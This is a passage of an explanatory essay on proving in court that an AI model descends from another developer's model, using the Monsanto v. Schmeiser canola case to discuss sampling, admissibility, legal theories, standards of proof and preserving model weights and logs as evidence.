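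A mark can also be missing from a related model for innocent reasons. The suspect may come from an earlier, unmarked version of the source, or both may descend from the same older model. A service may also have sent the test questions to a model other than the suspect. If the suspect's weights are available, the tester should compare them with the source's, whether or not the mark appears.

Planted marks can't help a developer trace descendants of a model it has already released without one. The developer can mark its next version, but that mark will help trace only models built from that version.

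## Monsanto v. Schmeiser: proving descent and unauthorized use in court

The inserted gene in a genetically modified crop acts somewhat like a planted mark, because a test for it can identify the plant and its offspring. The seed company Monsanto relied on such a test when it sued Percy Schmeiser, a Saskatchewan farmer, in 1998, alleging that he had grown canola with its patented gene without a licence. Three Canadian courts ruled on the case between 2001 and 2004, and they had to deal with disputed samples and conflicting test results.

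The gene lets canola survive the weedkiller Roundup. Farmers who wanted the seed paid Monsanto $15 an acre and agreed not to save any of the harvest for planting. Resistant canola looks like other canola, so the only ways to identify it are to test its DNA or to spray it with Roundup.

In the summer of 1997 Schmeiser sprayed Roundup around the power poles and ditches beside his fields and noticed that many canola plants survived. He then sprayed about three acres of one field, known in the case as field 2. About 60% of the plants there survived, and the survivors were thickest near the road. His hired man harvested them, and Schmeiser kept the seed in an old truck over the winter. In the spring he had a mill treat it for planting, mixed it with other seed and sowed 1,030 acres.

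### Who took the samples, and who held them

Monsanto's investigator collected the first samples in 1997 from public land beside two of the fields. The University of Saskatchewan grew seeds from them in 1997 and 2000 and sprayed the seedlings. According to the trial judgment, *Monsanto Canada Inc. and Monsanto Company and Percy Schmeiser and Schmeiser Enterprises* (MacKay, 2001), every seedling survived in five of six samples. Because the samples came from the roadside, where resistant plants were thickest, they are good evidence that the gene was present but poor evidence of how common it was across a field.

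The mill supplied the second set. It routinely kept some of each customer's seed from before and after treatment, and it gave Monsanto some of Schmeiser's without telling him. A company called Prairie Plant Systems grew and sprayed this seed for Monsanto, whose own laboratory then found the gene in all 30 leaves it tested from the survivors. Other portions of the mill's samples went to Schmeiser's side:

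| Route of the seed | Who tested it | Share of seedlings that survived Roundup |
|---|---|---|
| To Schmeiser's lawyer, then to the tester, 1999 | Mr. Freisen, in Winnipeg | 95–98% |
| To Schmeiser, 1999 | Schmeiser, in his yard | 63–65% |
| To Schmeiser, then to the tester | Mr. Freisen | About the same as Schmeiser's result |
| Directly from a grain company, 2000 | Mr. Freisen | 95–98% |

Freisen got a much lower figure only for seed that Schmeiser himself had handled. This suggests that something had happened to that portion, though the figures cannot show what. *Monsanto suit more about patents than GM canola* (The Western Producer, 2001) reports that MacKay disregarded the yard test.

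Monsanto took a third set of samples from the fields in 1998, partly under a court order of August 12. It had promised the court that it would contact Schmeiser's lawyer first and let a representative of Schmeiser attend. Monsanto's employee testified that Schmeiser declined to join the samplers, while Schmeiser testified that they refused to let him. MacKay did not decide whose account was right, but found that Monsanto had not breached the order. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed in *Monsanto Canada Inc. v. Schmeiser* (2002), because Schmeiser admitted knowing about the sampling beforehand and nothing indicated that he could not have attended.

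In the final ruling, *Monsanto Canada Inc. v. Schmeiser* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada put the resistant share of the whole 1998 crop at 95–98%. But Freisen got that figure from the mill's samples, and Schmeiser said he had mixed the treated seed with untreated seed before sowing. The share in the fields may have been somewhat lower, though this would hardly have changed the outcome.

### Why the judge accepted the evidence

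Schmeiser's lawyers argued that Monsanto had obtained many of its samples by trespassing and by breaking the court order, and that its collection and testing could not be trusted. According to The Western Producer's *Judge didn’t rule on Schmeiser’s credibility* (2001), MacKay said these concerns required him to "carefully weigh the evidence" but did not justify disregarding all of it, especially when several tests supported the same conclusion. Schmeiser could sue separately over any samples Monsanto had obtained improperly.

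The appeal court also held that the results were admissible, even assuming that Schmeiser owned the roadside plants and the mill's samples, because Canadian courts generally admit illegally obtained evidence in civil disputes.

MacKay was right to give weight to the agreement between tests, but if the mill had mislabelled a bag, every laboratory that tested its seed would have repeated the mistake. The roadside and field samples were a better check because they did not come from the mill. Schmeiser's side had also tested the seed and got 95–98% twice, which made it hard to blame the result on Monsanto's laboratory.

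### Why the gene's route to the farm did not matter

Monsanto first alleged that Schmeiser had somehow acquired its seed in 1997, but withdrew that allegation and every claim about the 1997 crop. Schmeiser suggested that wind, insects or passing trucks had brought the gene. A neighbour testified that a bag of the seed had fallen from his truck in the nearby town and broken open, and that he had later driven past Schmeiser's fields with a loosely covered load.

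MacKay accepted that some seed might have arrived this way, but Monsanto's expert, Keith Downey, persuaded him that none of the suggested sources could explain so much resistant canola of commercial quality. MacKay never decided how the canola got into Schmeiser's fields. Schmeiser's lawyers objected in their notice of appeal that he had been made to prove accidental contamination, when Monsanto should have had to prove that he obtained the seed wrongfully (*Schmeiser appeals*, The Western Producer, 2001).

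That objection failed because the case was about what Schmeiser did next. MacKay found that in 1998 he planted seed that he "knew or ought to have known" was resistant. Patent infringement does not require knowledge, and the Supreme Court of Canada put more emphasis on use. Courts presume that a business that possesses a patented invention is using it, but the business can rebut the presumption. A farmer might do so by showing that he did not want the plants, that he quickly arranged to have them removed, and that there were no more of them than stray seed would produce.

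Schmeiser isolated the resistant plants, saved their seed and sowed it. He argued that he had not used the invention because he had not sprayed the 1998 crop with Roundup. The court replied that a resistant crop is useful even without spraying because the farmer can spray if needed, much as a fire extinguisher is useful before there is a fire.

All nine judges held that the patent was valid, but they split five to four on infringement. The patent covered the gene and the cells containing it, and the court had ruled in 2002 that higher life forms such as plants cannot be patented. The four dissenters concluded that growing and selling plants could not infringe a patent limited to genes and cells. The majority compared the cells to patented Lego blocks, which a builder uses even if the finished structure is not patented.

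Monsanto won the case but received no money. It had chosen to claim Schmeiser's profits rather than damages, which the Federal Court of Appeal put at $15,450, or $15 for each of the 1,030 acres. MacKay awarded it $19,832 in profits. The Supreme Court cancelled that award because Schmeiser had sold the crop as animal feed and earned no more than he would have from ordinary canola. It left the rest of MacKay's order in place, including a ban on planting seed with the patented gene, and had each side pay its own costs. *Comment on Monsanto Canada Inc. v. Schmeiser* (Siebrasse, 2004) approves of combining a broad definition of use with a narrow remedy, arguing that an innocent farmer might technically infringe a patent but would have little to fear.

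### What a model's developer would have to prove

Monsanto had a patent on the gene, so it only had to show that Schmeiser's crop contained the gene and that he had used it. It did not have to prove that his plants descended from Monsanto's seed, because even someone who invents the same thing independently can infringe a patent. The developer of an open model would probably have to rely on copyright, contract or trade secret law instead, each of which requires different proof.

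Independent creation is a complete defence to copyright infringement, so the developer would have to prove that the defendant's weights descend from its own. It would also have to show that weights qualify for copyright protection, which is unsettled. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that hard work alone does not make a work copyrightable, and refused to protect the listings in a telephone directory. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the author of a copyrighted work must be human. A defendant could argue that a training algorithm, not a person, determined the weights. The developer could reply that its staff chose the data, architecture and training settings, but it would have to persuade the court that those choices amount to creative expression in the weights themselves.

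Even if weights are protected, a heavily retrained descendant could be a difficult case. The developer would have to show that the defendant had copied protected material, and a low p-value shows only that the models are related. A measure of how much of the original remains, such as cosine similarity, might be more useful, although it would not show how much of what remains is creative.

A contract claim does not depend on copyright, but the developer would have to prove that the defendant accepted the licence and then broke it. Someone who clicked "agree" before downloading the weights probably accepted it. A company that got them from another user's copy may not have agreed to anything. If weights have no copyright, people who never accepted the licence may not need its permission, so terms like the display requirement in Kimi K2.5's licence may not bind them.

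Trade secret law protects only information its owner has tried to keep secret, so it will not cover weights a developer has published. It could cover a leaked model such as Mistral's Miqu-70B, but the owner would then have to show that the defendant acquired or used the weights improperly. How the weights reached the defendant could therefore decide the case, although how the patented canola reached Schmeiser's land was irrelevant in his.

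A developer that won might not recover much money either. The Supreme Court of Canada compared Schmeiser's profit with what he would have made using the best alternative that did not infringe. If a court treated models the same way, a company that could have built an equally good product on another free model would owe little. A developer that gives its model away would also find it hard to claim lost licence fees. An order to credit the source model, or to stop using it, might be more useful to the developer.

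### Standards of proof and expert evidence

Canadian courts decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, and US courts use a similar standard, the preponderance of the evidence. The developer must show that its claim is more likely true than not, which takes far less proof than a criminal conviction. A low false positive rate may still not be enough on its own. In the earlier example of a search through 10,000 services, only 47% of Stemma's flags were correct, so a flag alone would fall just short of the standard. The same flag would easily meet it if there were already good reason to suspect the service.

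Before a US federal court weighs expert evidence, the judge decides whether to admit it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed five things for judges to consider: whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant field generally accepts it. A method need not satisfy all five. Under a rule revised in December 2023, the side offering the expert must show that the method is probably reliable and that the expert has probably applied it reliably to the case.

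The three main kinds of model test differ most in their error rates:

| Type of test | Error rate | Likely objection in court |
|---|---|---|
| Matching hidden units in two sets of weights (the Stanford tests) | Set by the tester, provided that training treated all hidden units alike | The result does not show which model came first |
| Comparing replies with those of control models | Measured on benchmarks, but varies with the controls and the prompt format | Shared training data could explain the match |
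| Secret answers selected by a hash (Chain & Hash) | About 7 in 10,000 for two right answers out of ten | The accuser may have chosen the questions after seeing the suspect's replies |

All three methods are testable, because researchers can run them on models of known origin. The Stanford tests have the strongest case for admission. Their error rate follows from a proof, Zhu and colleagues checked it on 141 unrelated pairs, and a major conference accepted the paper after peer review. A planted mark could have nearly as strong a case if the developer had published a digest of the questions before release. Evidence from replies alone is easier to challenge, because the opposing expert could repeat the test with different controls and might get a different answer.

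All of these tests are weak on standards and general acceptance. Researchers use different thresholds and disagree on what to call a planted mark. Several have also written warnings that a defendant's lawyer would quote, such as Stemma's advice not to enforce a licence on its score alone. A judge could still admit such a test as one piece of evidence among several.

An expert also has to disclose enough for the other side to check the work. In the maize dispute, Genetic ID refused to publish its method, which would be a serious handicap in court. The questions used to detect planted marks lose their value once they are public, so the court could let only the two sides' experts see them.

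### Keeping the evidence intact

The mill's samples were valuable because a third party had set them aside before the lawsuit. After the suit began, advice from Schmeiser's lawyers led to the destruction of all the seed saved from his 1998 crop, according to the Federal Court of Appeal. The samples from the mill and the fields remained.

Weights are easier to preserve than seed. A tester who downloads a suspect model should immediately compute a digest of every file and submit the digests to a timestamping service. Both sides' experts can then confirm that they have identical files. Freisen's conflicting results would be much easier to explain if the samples had been files, because comparing digests would have shown whether one had changed. A digest does not show where a file came from, so the tester should also record the download address and have someone independent download the same files,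 or ask the hosting site for its own copy.

If the suspect model is available only online, the tester has to preserve its replies. The log should contain each prompt and complete reply, the time, the account, the advertised model name and the sampling settings, and the same information for the control models. Timestamping the log each day would guard against later changes, but an accuser could still invent replies before timestamping them. It would be safer for an independent examiner to send the queries, or for both sides to send them at the same time.

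The tester should finish this work before complaining, because a provider can replace a model within minutes of receiving a letter. It may do so for ordinary reasons, such as a planned update. Once a lawsuit is likely, US law generally requires both sides to preserve relevant evidence, and a court can order them to. In May 2025, for example, a US judge in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

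The court can also order access to the model's weights. US procedure lets one side ask to inspect and test relevant items that the other side holds, with limits to protect trade secrets. A test of the model's replies may justify such a request, even if it would be too weak to win at trial. A neutral expert could run an agreed program on the provider's premises and report only the results, so the provider would not have to give its weights to a competitor.

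The order should settle the details that the two sides disputed in Schmeiser's case, such as who may attend and what notice they get. It should also specify which version of the model the expert will examine, because a provider might have several. To check that the files are the right ones, the expert can run the inspected model on the prompts in the earlier log, with the same settings, and compare the replies. If the replies differ by more than the usual variation between runs, the expert should ask for the deployment records before comparing any weights. If the parties dispute which model descends from the other, the order should also cover the earliest training checkpoints.
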